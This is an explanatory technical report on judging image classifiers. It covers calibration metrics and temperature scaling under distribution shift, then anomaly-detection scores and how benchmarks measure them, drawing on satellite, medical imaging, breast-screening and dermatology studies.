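The labelled images used to measure a classifier's accuracy on a new camera can also be used to check whether its confidence is justified. Researchers group predictions made with similar confidence and compare that confidence with the share that were correct. They need many predictions because a single one made with 80% confidence is either right or wrong, and neither result shows whether 80% was justified.

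### Top-label and full-vector calibration

Top-label calibration concerns only the class that the classifier chose. Let y be the correct label, ŷ the predicted label and ĉ the confidence. A classifier has top-label calibration if, for every confidence value c:

P(y = ŷ | ĉ = c) = c

In words, 80% of the predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right, and likewise for every other value.

Full-vector calibration is stricter, because it covers the probabilities of all the classes. If p̂ is the full list of softmax probabilities for an image, then for every possible list q and every class k:

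P(y = k | p̂ = q) = q_k

Suppose the retina classifier gives a large group of images the same probabilities: 0.70 for healthy, 0.25 for diabetic retinopathy and 0.05 for glaucoma. In fact, 70% of these eyes are healthy, 5% have retinopathy and 25% have glaucoma. Top-label calibration is perfect for this group because the label "healthy" has a confidence of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time. But a doctor who used these probabilities to decide which disease to look for first would choose retinopathy, although glaucoma is five times as common in the group.

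Most published calibration scores measure only the confidence in the top label. That is enough if users see one label and one percentage, but not if they also rely on lower-ranked labels.

### Expected calibration error on 100 images

Confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, and few predictions share exactly the same one. The expected calibration error, or ECE, gets around this by sorting predictions into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8. In each bin it compares the average confidence with the accuracy, then averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

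ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of images in bin b, N is the total number, acc_b is the share of the bin's labels that are right, and conf_b is its average confidence. For 100 invented images in three bins, the calculation is:

| Images | Confidence | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 54 (90%) | 0.05 | 0.030 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 18 (60%) | 0.15 | 0.045 |
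| 10 | 0.55 | 5 (50%) | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.85 on average | 77 (77%) | | ECE = 0.080 |

So confidence differs from accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. More than half of that difference comes from the middle group, although it holds less than a third of the images.

ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so it does not show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models and Their Sensitivity to Distribution Shifts* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) also reports a signed version, average confidence minus accuracy. In the example, this is 0.85 − 0.77 = +0.08, which matches the ECE because all three groups are overconfident. If some had been underconfident, the signed figure would have been smaller than the ECE.

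Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS error = √[Σ_b (n_b / N) × (acc_b − conf_b)²]

For the 100 images this gives 0.092, which is higher than the ECE because squaring gives extra weight to the large gap in the middle bin. The calibration errors quoted earlier from the PixMix study use this measure, so they are not directly comparable with ECE figures. Maximum calibration error reports only the gap in the worst bin, which here is 0.15.

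The Brier score dates from a 1950 article on weather forecasting and needs no bins. It compares the whole list of probabilities with the truth, counting the correct class as 1 and every other class as 0:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_k (p̂_ik − y_ik)²

The score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. If the classifier has two classes, each correct label given with confidence 0.95 adds 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005 to the sum, and each wrong one adds 0.95² + 0.95² = 1.805. The average over all 100 images is 0.319.

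This figure has two parts. The first is twice the square of the RMS error, or 0.017, and would fall to zero if the confidences were corrected to 0.90, 0.60 and 0.50. The second, 0.302, would remain because the classifier would still have low confidence in many of its predictions and misclassify 23 images. The Brier score measures accuracy and calibration together, so when it worsens on shifted images, the cause may be more errors, worse calibration or both.

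### How bins and small samples distort the score

ECE can understate miscalibration when the bins are wide. For example, a classifier might make 50 predictions at confidence 0.82, of which 92% are right, and 50 at 0.98, of which 88% are right. Each group is off by 0.10, but a bin from 0.8 to 1.0 combines them. Their average confidence and accuracy are then both 0.90, so the ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.9 raises the ECE to 0.10.

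ECE can also be too high when a bin holds few images. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier will not be right on exactly eight of every ten images labelled with 80% confidence. Sometimes it will be right on seven and sometimes on nine, and because the formula ignores the sign, these accidents add up instead of cancelling out. In a bin of n images with confidence c, luck alone produces an average gap of roughly

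0.8 × √[c(1 − c) / n]

With c = 0.8, that is about 0.10 for ten images and 0.01 for 1,000. Narrower bins reduce the first distortion but worsen the second, because each bin holds fewer images. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls the need for bins a major limitation of ECE and reports the Brier score alongside it.

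Small differences in ECE are therefore weak evidence, especially between studies that use different bins. Lehmann and colleagues use 15 bins, and three of their four classification test sets hold only about 1,000 images. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of medical image classifiers, uses 20 bins. It also reports a variant called adaptive calibration error and repeats each experiment with three random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training. When only the seed changed, the standard deviation of the ECE was 0.0025 for the steadiest model and 0.025 for one of the least steady, so a difference of 0.01 between two such models could easily be due to chance.

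### Zero calibration error from a useless score

Suppose we keep the classifier's 100 labels but assign each a confidence of 0.77. All the predictions fall into one bin and 77% of them are right, so the ECE is zero. But the confidence doesn't show which 77 are right. The table compares this constant score with the original and corrected confidences. The last column gives the AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones, with ties counted as half.

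| Confidence attached to the same labels | ECE | Brier score | AUROC, right against wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.95, 0.75 or 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.319 | 0.73 |
| Corrected: 0.90, 0.60 or 0.50 | 0 | 0.302 | 0.73 |
| Always 0.77 | 0 | 0.354 | 0.50 |

The difference matters to a doctor who has time to recheck only 40 of the 100 images. With the original scores, she would recheck the 40 least confident predictions and find 17 of the 23 errors. With a constant score, she would have to pick images at random and would find about nine.

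Correcting the confidences removes the calibration error but leaves the AUROC at 0.73, because the order of the three groups does not change. The Brier score depends on both calibration and ranking and is worst for the constant score, so it is worth reporting. Measures of risk and coverage test ranking more directly.

Real models show a milder version of the same problem. Lehmann and colleagues included a baseline that passes satellite images through random filters and trains only the final layer. It classified 74% of ordinary test images correctly, against 85% for models pretrained on satellite or aerial images. The baseline's ECE was 0.039, close to the pretrained models' 0.034, so a buyer who looked only at calibration would hardly have noticed which classifier was better.

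### Temperature scaling

The best-known way to correct a classifier's confidence is temperature scaling, which divides all its logits by one number, T. In their 2017 study, Guo and colleagues found that modern networks tended to be overconfident and that this simple correction worked remarkably well on familiar data. It takes four steps:

1. Train the classifier in the usual way and leave it unchanged from then on.
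2. Run it on labelled images that it did not train on, and record the logits.
3. Find the value of T that gives the correct labels the highest probability overall.
4. Divide the logits of each new image by T before applying softmax.

In the third step, a computer minimises the average negative log-likelihood, where z_i is the list of logits for image i and y_i is its correct label:

−(1/N) Σ_i log softmax(z_i / T)_{y_i}

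This penalty is small when the correct class has a high probability and very large when its probability is near zero. An overconfident classifier therefore gets a T above 1, which brings the probabilities closer together, and an underconfident one gets a T below 1, which spreads them out.

The retina image from the first section had logits of 4, 2 and 1, and probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The label is still "healthy" because dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes which one is largest. Accuracy therefore stays the same.

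Since T is a single number, it cannot correct every group separately. If the 100 invented images come from a classifier with two classes, the best T is about 1.45, and it changes the three confidences as follows:

| Original confidence | After scaling | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The ECE falls from 0.08 to about 0.04. The most confident group is now slightly underconfident, and the other two are still overconfident. A larger T would make those two less overconfident but the first more underconfident.

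Temperature scaling also preserves the ranking of images by confidence when there are two classes, but it can change the ranking when there are three or more. For example, an image with logits of 3, 1 and 1 starts with confidence 0.79, and one with logits of 3, 2 and −5 starts with 0.73. At T = 2 their confidences are 0.58 and 0.62, which reverses their order. The first image has two weak alternatives to its top class, while the second has one strong alternative, and a higher temperature gives the extra alternative more weight. Each image keeps its label, but a clinic that sends the least confident cases to a doctor might now send different ones.

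T also depends on the images used to fit it. If they all came from the old camera, T corrects the classifier's overconfidence on that camera's images, and the procedure does not adjust T for the new camera.

### Calibration under shift

Lehmann and colleagues summarise an influential 2019 test by Ovadia and colleagues, in which temperature scaling worked well on familiar data but often failed under even moderate shift. Much of the later work used artificially corrupted photographs, which are a poor guide to natural changes, as Taori and colleagues showed for accuracy.

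Roschewitz and colleagues tested calibration on realistic shifts. They trained 420 models for eight tasks, including breast density on mammograms, disease in chest X-rays, diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs and tumours in tissue slides. The shifts were changes of scanner, hospital, country, patient population, camera-trap location or image style. In the retinal task, the familiar images came from one collection and the shifted images from two others, with different locations and equipment. Across all three collections, the cameras ranged from high-quality scanners to mobile phones.

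The researchers combined five ways of training a classifier with ten ways of correcting its confidence after training. Two of the training methods discourage extreme confidence. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower number, and entropy regularisation adds a penalty for very lopsided probabilities. Before any correction, using both methods together gave the lowest ECE on shifted images in seven of the eight tasks. On two sets of everyday photographs, the ECE was half that of ordinary training. Neither method did as well alone. Once the researchers corrected the confidence, however, no training method was consistently better than the ordinary one, so developers who plan to use temperature scaling have little need for a special training method.

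Corrections for single models worked best under shift when they were fitted with a few unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, added to the usual calibration set. More elaborate corrections designed for shifted data did not reliably beat simple ones. One sets a separate temperature for each image based on its distance from the training images in the network's internal representation. It helped considerably with unfamiliar mammography scanners, did little for several tasks, and made calibration worse on tissue slides when combined with some other corrections.

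On five of the eight tasks, methods that lowered the ECE on shifted images tended to raise it on familiar ones, and the effect was especially strong for the corrections that used unrelated images. A plausible reason is that these methods lower confidence on both kinds of image, which improves calibration where the classifier is overconfident but worsens it where confidence was already right.

In the invented clinic, accuracy was 95% on the 800 familiar images and 80% on the 150 from the new camera. An average confidence of 95% on both therefore leaves no gap for the old camera and a 15-point gap for the new one. If a correction lowers average confidence to 88% on both, the gap for the new camera shrinks to 8 points, but a 7-point gap opens for the old one. Averaged over all 950 images, the gap grows from about 2 points to about 7. The correction would reduce this average only if more than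 half of the images came from the new camera. The clinic might still prefer the correction if overconfidence is much more dangerous than underconfidence, but the ECE counts both equally, so it can't be used to make that choice.

Calibration improved on both familiar and shifted images when training started from a foundation model, a network pretrained on a very large collection, instead of from scratch. A comparison of models of different sizes indicated that the pretraining, not the size, was responsible. Averaging the predictions of three models also improved calibration on both kinds of image. Applying temperature scaling to each model before averaging gave better calibration on shifted images, while applying it to the average usually gave better calibration on familiar ones. Adding unrelated images, which had helped single models, often made these groups of models worse, so advice about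 calibrating one model may be wrong for a system that combines several.

### Satellite images under cloud

Lehmann and colleagues tested foundation models on satellite and aerial pictures, and their results are less encouraging. They took 16 networks and trained only a new final layer on each, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. Eight of the networks had learned from satellite or aerial pictures and seven from ordinary photographs. The last was the baseline with random filters. These are average results for four classification tasks, with the corruptions at the middle level:

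| Test images | Accuracy, all 16 networks | ECE, satellite pretraining | ECE, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Cloud | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Sensor noise | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

Nearly all the calibration errors were towards overconfidence. The two groups had almost the same average ECE on clean images, but the satellite-trained networks had a higher average ECE on corrupted images, for every corruption type and severity. Results on clean images also did little to predict which networks would do best on corrupted ones. Lehmann and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Between clean images and moderate cloud, τ was 0.39 for accuracy and only 0.07 for ECE. Neither figure is precise with 16 networks, but agreement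 between the rankings weakened as severity increased for all three corruptions.

Temperature scaling made almost no difference. The researchers fitted the temperature T on 400 clean images for each task, since a developer who had never seen the clouds would have to do the same. Under moderate cloud, the average ECE of the satellite-trained networks went from 0.400 to 0.403. The networks were already close to calibrated on clean images, so there was little error for the fitting to correct.

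Temperature scaling worsened calibration for one network, Swin-Tiny, raising its ECE under moderate cloud from 0.09 to about 0.16. Before scaling, Swin-Tiny had the lowest ECE of the 16 networks under moderate cloud but the highest on clean images, at 0.064. It was probably underconfident on clean images, and that lower confidence happened to suit cloudy images until scaling raised it.

Another remedy had the same trade-off that Roschewitz and colleagues found. Lehmann and colleagues replaced the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents a range of possible classifiers instead of just one. This roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Averaging five separately trained final layers helped partly, but for one network it reduced the ECE under moderate cloud and increased it under the heaviest cloud.

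It is uncertain why the satellite-trained networks were more overconfident. Their internal representations changed less when the image was corrupted, so the final layer may have received too little signal of the corruption. But this is only a correlation, and one satellite-trained network, Panopticon, had very stable representations yet was the least overconfident by one of the study's measures. The two groups also differed in design, size and training methods.

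The study's results under the most extreme conditions need cautious reading. At the highest severity, cloud covers the whole image, and a person might not be able to identify the land beneath it either. Low accuracy is then unavoidable, but a well-calibrated network would also have low confidence. The corruptions were also artificial, and Lehmann and colleagues never retrained the networks themselves, whereas Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned theirs. The two studies' findings are therefore compatible, since pretraining can improve calibration under some shifts without lowering a network's confidence when most of the picture disappears.

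### Medical models that learn from images and text

MVC-Bench examines vision-language models, which learn to match images with written descriptions. Sharifdeen and colleagues adapted eight such models to retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays by adjusting the text prompt that represents each class, usually with 16 training examples. They tested seven approaches to calibration, including no adaptation at all, on familiar data and on images from other collections. These three results use the basic method, without any calibration technique:

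| Model and task | Accuracy, familiar to shifted | ECE, familiar to shifted |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, retina | 69% to 33% | 0.044 to 0.337 |
| BioMedCLIP, chest X-ray | 74% to 75% | 0.078 to 0.090 |
| MedCLIP, chest X-ray | 66% to 79% | 0.240 to 0.290 |

In the first row, calibration and accuracy both get worse, much as they did under cloud. In the last row, accuracy improves by 13 percentage points but calibration still gets worse, so a user who checked only accuracy would think the move had gone well. BioMedCLIP and MedCLIP were both trained on medical data, so medical pretraining alone does not explain the difference between them. Sharifdeen and colleagues suggest that BioMedCLIP's much larger and broader training set may be one cause.

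The method with the best calibration on familiar images was rarely a safe choice for shifted ones. Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked the methods by ECE on familiar data and again on shifted data, in 30 comparisons. The average rank correlation (τ) was −0.06, and 17 of the 30 were negative. None showed significant agreement, although with so few methods ranked, the test could detect only very strong agreement. The average is more informative, and it suggests that the ranking on familiar data was close to useless for predicting the ranking on shifted data.

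Sharifdeen and colleagues also propose a method that widens the margin between the correct class's logit and the others while limiting how much the margins vary. The method had the lowest ECE in 10 of 12 settings on familiar data, but in only 4 of 12 under shift. Testing it only on familiar images would have overstated how well it generalises.

### A software upgrade in breast screening

A change of equipment altered an AI tool's scores in data from a Scottish breast-screening service. In a retrospective study, researchers in Aberdeen ran Mia, a commercial program, on 55,916 stored examinations from 2016 to 2019. Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1 and flags the woman for further tests if the score reaches a threshold. The program did not affect anyone's care during the study.

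At the manufacturer's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia flagged 47.7% of the women, whereas the screening service had recalled 5.0%. The manufacturer then used some of the local data to choose a higher threshold, 0.2938. This revealed a sudden jump in the share of women flagged on four of the five mammography machines, at a different date for each. Each jump coincided with the installation of new software on the machine, while Mia had not changed.

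| Share of women flagged each month | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, threshold 0.2938 | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
| First human reader | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |

Judging by the human reader's figures, the women were unlikely to have suddenly become more ill. The manufacturer eventually set separate thresholds for the two software versions, 0.2712 and 0.4319. On examinations not used to choose these thresholds, Mia flagged 13.0% of women, including 277 of the 303 with screen-detected cancers.

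The study measured a shift in scores and its effect at a fixed threshold. The researchers called the choice of new thresholds "calibration", but they did not measure calibration in the sense used here. They did not compare the scores with how often women at each score had cancer, and they reported neither ECE nor a Brier score.

Their figures do show, however, that the scores were too high to be calibrated probabilities of cancer even before the upgrade, and were further off afterwards. If the scores had been calibrated, their average would have matched the cancer rate, about 1.1% including cancers that appeared between screenings. Before the upgrade, at least 8.3% of women each month scored 0.2938 or more, so the average score was at least 2.4%. The same calculation gives an average of at least 7% after the upgrade.

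Mia still ranked women well, with an AUROC of 0.95 over the whole period for separating women with cancers found at screening from the others. A hospital that looked only at this figure would not have known that the original threshold would flag nearly half of the women.

Similar problems have appeared elsewhere. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* examined a program on three types of machine and found that setting a separate threshold for each type reduced the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial of Google's system at 12 sites, where researchers again had to adjust the threshold because of a distribution shift. Such adjustments require local examinations with known outcomes, which can be scarce just after a change. In Scotland, there were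 so few confirmed cancers from after the upgrade that the manufacturer needed 35 additional cases to set a stable threshold.

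## Measuring anomaly rejection

An anomaly detector depends on a threshold, as Mia did in the Scottish screening data, but uses the threshold to decide whether an image belongs to the classifier's task.

Setting up a detector takes four steps:

1. Choose a score that should differ between familiar images and anomalies.
2. Compute it for familiar images that the classifier did not train on.
3. Set a threshold that accepts a chosen share of them, often 95%.
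4. Compute the score for each new image, and withhold the label if the score falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

A developer can set the detector's threshold without any anomalies. Given 1,000 familiar images, for example, the developer can choose a threshold that rejects 50 of them. The detector will then raise a false alarm on about 5% of similar images, but the developer still won't know how many anomalies it will catch.

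### Four detection scores

The simplest score is the highest softmax probability, max_c p_c. It assumes that a classifier will be less confident about images it was not trained for. This assumption fails in cases like the shoe that the retina classifier labelled "healthy".

The energy score keeps the information about the size of the logits that softmax discards:

energy score = log[exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

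Strictly, the energy is the negative of this number. The retina image, with logits of 4, 2 and 1, scores 4.2. The shoe, with each logit ten lower, scores −5.8, so a threshold can separate them. The method fails if the shoe produces large logits.

Other scores use the features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features f lie from the nearest class average μ_c:

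D(x) = min_c (f − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)

The covariance matrix Σ records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An image one unit from the class average on the first feature alone has a distance of 1, but an image one unit away on the second alone has a distance of 100, because training images almost never vary that much on the second feature.

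The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from f to the k-th closest training feature vector. It requires no assumption about how each class's features are distributed, but the system has to store and search the training features.

ViM, short for Virtual-logit Matching, combines features and logits. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, describe its two parts. It finds the directions in which the training features hardly vary, and measures how far a new image's features extend in those directions. It then converts that length, ‖r‖, into an additional logit for an imaginary class, "none of these":

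p_0 = exp(α‖r‖) / [exp(α‖r‖) + exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

The constant α puts the new logit on the same scale as the others. A high p_0 indicates an anomaly. For the retina image with logits of 4, 2 and 1, an additional logit of 1 gives p_0 = 0.04, and one of 6 gives 0.86. ViM can therefore reject an image with unusual features even when its original logits look confident.

### AUROC and the false-positive rate

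In anomaly detection, AUROC is the probability that a random anomaly receives a higher anomaly score than a random familiar image. It does not depend on the choice of threshold or on which group researchers call positive.

The false-positive rate at 95% true positives, often written FPR95, does depend on that choice. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that papers disagree about which group is positive, and that some never specify it. The two versions measure different errors:

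| Positive group | Where the threshold goes | What FPR95 measures |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 95% of familiar images accepted | Share of anomalies accepted |
| Anomalies | 95% of anomalies rejected | Share of familiar images rejected |

Gutbrod and colleagues' benchmark defines FPR95 ambiguously. They say they treat anomalies as positive, but they describe FPR95 as the rate when 95% of the familiar data is correctly classified, which fits the convention that familiar data is positive. In this report, FPR95 means the share of anomalies accepted as familiar at that threshold.

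Researchers can also make a detector look better by choosing a new threshold for each set of anomalies. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared two detectors for classifiers trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. ODIN adjusts the softmax confidence of an ordinary trained network, and SNGP builds a sense of distance into the network itself. With one threshold for each detector, set to reject 5% of familiar images, they missed these shares of the anomalies:

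| Anomalies | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: missed | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | 0.991 | 4% | 0.974 | 14% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.979 | 11% | 0.991 | 5% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.899 | 51% | 0.991 | 5% |

ODIN is better on the first set but much worse on the last. When the researchers chose its threshold to suit the house numbers, ODIN missed only 18.5% of them and wrongly rejected the same share of familiar images. A clinic cannot tune the threshold this way because it does not know which anomalies will arrive.

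Humblot-Renaux and colleagues propose AUTC, which averages the false positive and false negative rates over every threshold from 0 to 1. Detectors do better on AUTC when their scores leave a wide gap between normal and anomalous images, so that a slightly misplaced threshold causes few extra errors. But stretching or squeezing the scores changes AUTC even if the images' ranking stays the same, so two detectors that would make the same decisions with suitably chosen thresholds can get different AUTC values.

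### When anomalies are rare

The usefulness of a detector's flags depends on how common anomalies are, but AUROC and FPR95 do not. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are anomalies. Its detector catches 80% of the anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of the other images. It therefore flags 80 anomalies and 495 other images, so only 14% of the flagged images are anomalies.

If π is the share of anomalies, r the share of them that the detector catches and f the share of familiar images it wrongly flags, then:

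share of flags that are real = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

The same detector gives very different results as the mix changes:

| Anomalies in 10,000 images | Caught | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

Test sets often contain similar numbers of familiar images and anomalies, as in the top row, but the mix in a clinic is more likely to resemble one of the lower rows. With 100 anomalies, a detector that catches 80% of them would have to wrongly flag only 0.8% of familiar images for half of its flags to be real.

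The detector may still be worth having. Only 20 of the 9,425 images it accepts are anomalies, so their share falls from 1% to 0.2%. Whether that justifies checking 575 images by hand depends on how long each takes and how much harm a missed anomaly would do.

### How benchmarks choose their anomalies

Since almost anything could be an anomaly, every benchmark tests only a small selection of them. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, researchers usually treat the animals and objects in CIFAR-100 as near anomalies and house numbers as far ones.

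In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) object that the choice of datasets is arbitrary and that no existing measure of nearness is independent of the model. They define near anomalies as images that look like the familiar ones but show something else, and far anomalies as images that differ in both appearance and content. To produce near anomalies, they trained an image generator to imitate the familiar images while making a group of classifiers disagree about the class. Leading detectors did worse on these images than on the usual test sets. But disagreement among classifiers is a kind of anomaly score, so the definition is not fully independent of the models either.

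OpenOOD, the main benchmark for natural photographs, classes anomalies as near if they resemble the familiar images in content or style, and far if they differ in both. A later version also includes covariate-shifted images in the familiar set, so rejecting them lowers a detector's score. Gutbrod and colleagues prefer to test those images separately, since a hospital with a fragile classifier may want to be alerted to a change of scanner.

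Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found that many anomaly test sets for ImageNet classifiers contained objects from ImageNet's own classes, in some cases in more than half of the images. They built a new test set, NINCO, and checked every image in it for such objects.

These mislabelled "anomalies" can distort results badly. Suppose that 20% of a test set's anomalies actually show known classes, and that a perfect detector scores them like any other familiar images. It will rank them as more anomalous than correctly labelled familiar images only half the time, so its measured AUROC will be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Its FPR95 will be 19% instead of zero, because it correctly accepts 95% of the mislabelled images. A worse detector could beat it by recognising only the photographic style of the anomaly collection, rejecting every image in it and achieving an AUROC of 1.

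OpenMIBOOD applies the near and far categories to medicine. It has three classifiers, each with its own anomalies:

| Classifier's task | Near anomalies | Far anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Find dividing cells in tumour tissue | Other cancers, some from dogs | Cervical and breast cells prepared with other stains |
| Name the instrument in gallbladder surgery | Different instruments, other operations | Bowel polyps, cataract surgery |
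| Tell Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on brain MRI | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | MRI of the heart or abdomen |

The CT scans show the same people as the MRI scans, so the correct labels are still "Alzheimer's" and "normal". Strictly, this is a covariate shift. Gutbrod and colleagues count the scans as near anomalies because a classifier trained on MRI cannot be expected to read them reliably. This is sensible, but it means that what counts as an anomaly depends partly on a judgement about what the classifier can do.

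### Rankings that change with the images

Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 detection methods, all of which work on a classifier that has already been trained. These are the AUROC values on near anomalies for five of them:

| Score | Tumour tissue | Surgery | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Energy | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
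| Mahalanobis distance | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| ViM | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Feature-based scores did better on medical images, whereas scores based on logits or probabilities tended to do better on ImageNet. ViM came closest to doing well on both, averaging 0.81 on the medical near anomalies and 0.72 on the ImageNet benchmark. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may make their features cluster more tightly, but they have not tested this explanation.

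The energy score of 0.40 for surgery is worse than chance. The classifier was more confident about some unfamiliar instruments than about familiar ones. When it labelled an image "grasper", its average confidence was 79% for familiar images and 94% for images from robotic kidney surgery on pigs. Its features for the robotic instruments clustered near the grasper class, which it seems to have used for images that did not clearly fit another class.

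Far anomalies were not always easier to detect. On the surgical task, ViM's AUROC was 0.81 for near anomalies but 0.55 for far ones, which were images of bowel polyps and cataract operations. A person would find the far images much more obviously foreign, so human judgements of distance are a poor guide to how hard an anomaly is to detect.

A version of the Mahalanobis method that combines distances from many layers of the network scored highest, averaging 0.96 on near anomalies, but this figure is misleading. The method separated tissue almost perfectly when the cancer, species, scanner and laboratory all differed from the training data, but did much worse when only the type of cancer differed. The early layers of a network respond to simple properties such as edges and colours, so the method was probably recognising the equipment, much as the networks of Zech and colleagues recognised the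 hospital. The method also used examples of anomalies to weight the layers, and the other methods' settings were tuned on samples from the near-anomaly datasets. A hospital would have no such samples of an unexpected disease.

### Skin conditions missing from training

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) avoided that problem by taking known and unknown conditions from the same clinics. It used 14,427 stored cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Each case had up to six photographs, taken by medical assistants with ordinary digital cameras, and dermatologists supplied the diagnoses. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases each became the known classes.

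The other 199 conditions were too rare for the classifier to learn individually, and some had only one case. Such conditions together made up about 20% of cases in the wider collection from which the data came. The researchers divided the 199 conditions into three groups, with 68 for training, 66 for choosing settings and 65 for the final test. The test contained 1,192 cases of known conditions and 937 cases of conditions the classifier had never seen. No patient appeared in more than one group.

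They compared standard scores with methods that learn from the rare training conditions. The simplest of these adds one class called "other". The researchers' own method adds a separate class for each of the 68 rare conditions, then sums their probabilities to get an anomaly score:

p(outlier | x) = Σ_c p(c | x), over the 68 rare training conditions

Training penalises the network for choosing the wrong condition and adds a penalty, weighted at 0.1, for confusing common conditions with rare ones. A new rare condition may not look much like any one of the 68 rare conditions used in training, but the network can still assign a high total probability to those 68.

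| Method | AUROC, unseen against known | Accuracy on known conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.681 | 69.1% |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.721 | 69.1% |
| One "other" class | 0.756 | 72.8% |
| 68 rare classes | 0.794 | 74.0% |
| Five 68-class models combined | 0.830 | 76.3% |

Mahalanobis distance came last here, although it was among the better methods in OpenMIBOOD. Roy and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because some conditions had too few cases to estimate how 512 features vary together. Feature-based scores are therefore not a safe default for medical images in general.

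AUROC also rose with the number of rare conditions in training. It was 0.731 with 17 conditions, barely better than with none, and rose to 0.774 with 34 and 0.787 with 51. It was still rising slowly at 68, so more conditions might have helped further. Raising the weight of the additional penalty from 0.1 to 1 cut accuracy on known conditions to 50.5% and AUROC to 0.713.

Even the combined model would be hard to use as an automatic filter, because at the threshold where it handled 95% of one group correctly, it got 61.4% of the other wrong. A clinic using it would have to accept either many missed conditions or many needless referrals.

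Somewhat reassuringly, the AUROC was higher for conditions that could cause death or permanent harm if untreated (0.892) than for low-risk ones (0.833), though only 64 test cases were high-risk. The AUROC for people with the darkest skin was 0.943, but this was based on 28 known and 18 unseen cases, too few to support a conclusion.

Roy and colleagues also estimated the total penalty for errors at different thresholds. They set the penalty at 1 for a wrong label and 0.5 for an unnecessary refusal to label a known condition, values that a dermatologist approved. The total was lowest when the model caught 92% of the unseen conditions. That threshold would probably be too strict for the clinics, because unseen conditions made up 44% of the test, while rare conditions made up only about 20% of the original collection. The penalty is also the same for a missed melanoma as for a missed wart.

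The study improves on most benchmarks by taking known and unseen conditions from the same sites and cameras, so a detector could not succeed merely by recognising the equipment. But the researchers left out patients with more than one condition, whom a real clinic would have to see, and the model did not influence anyone's treatment.

### Are detectors answering the wrong question?

The scores described so far measure either how uncertain the classifier is or how unusual its features are. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither kind of score measures whether an image lies outside the task, and that better formulas cannot fix this.

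Li and colleagues argue that training a network only to tell cats from trucks and aeroplanes does not reward it for learning features that distinguish cats from dogs. They trained such a network, which classified its three classes with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

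Even when the features contain the necessary information, a detector may have no way to select the right ones. When Li and colleagues used the actual anomalies to select features for the Mahalanobis method, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one set of anomalies made detection worse on others, so a developer cannot choose the right features without knowing what kind of anomaly to expect.

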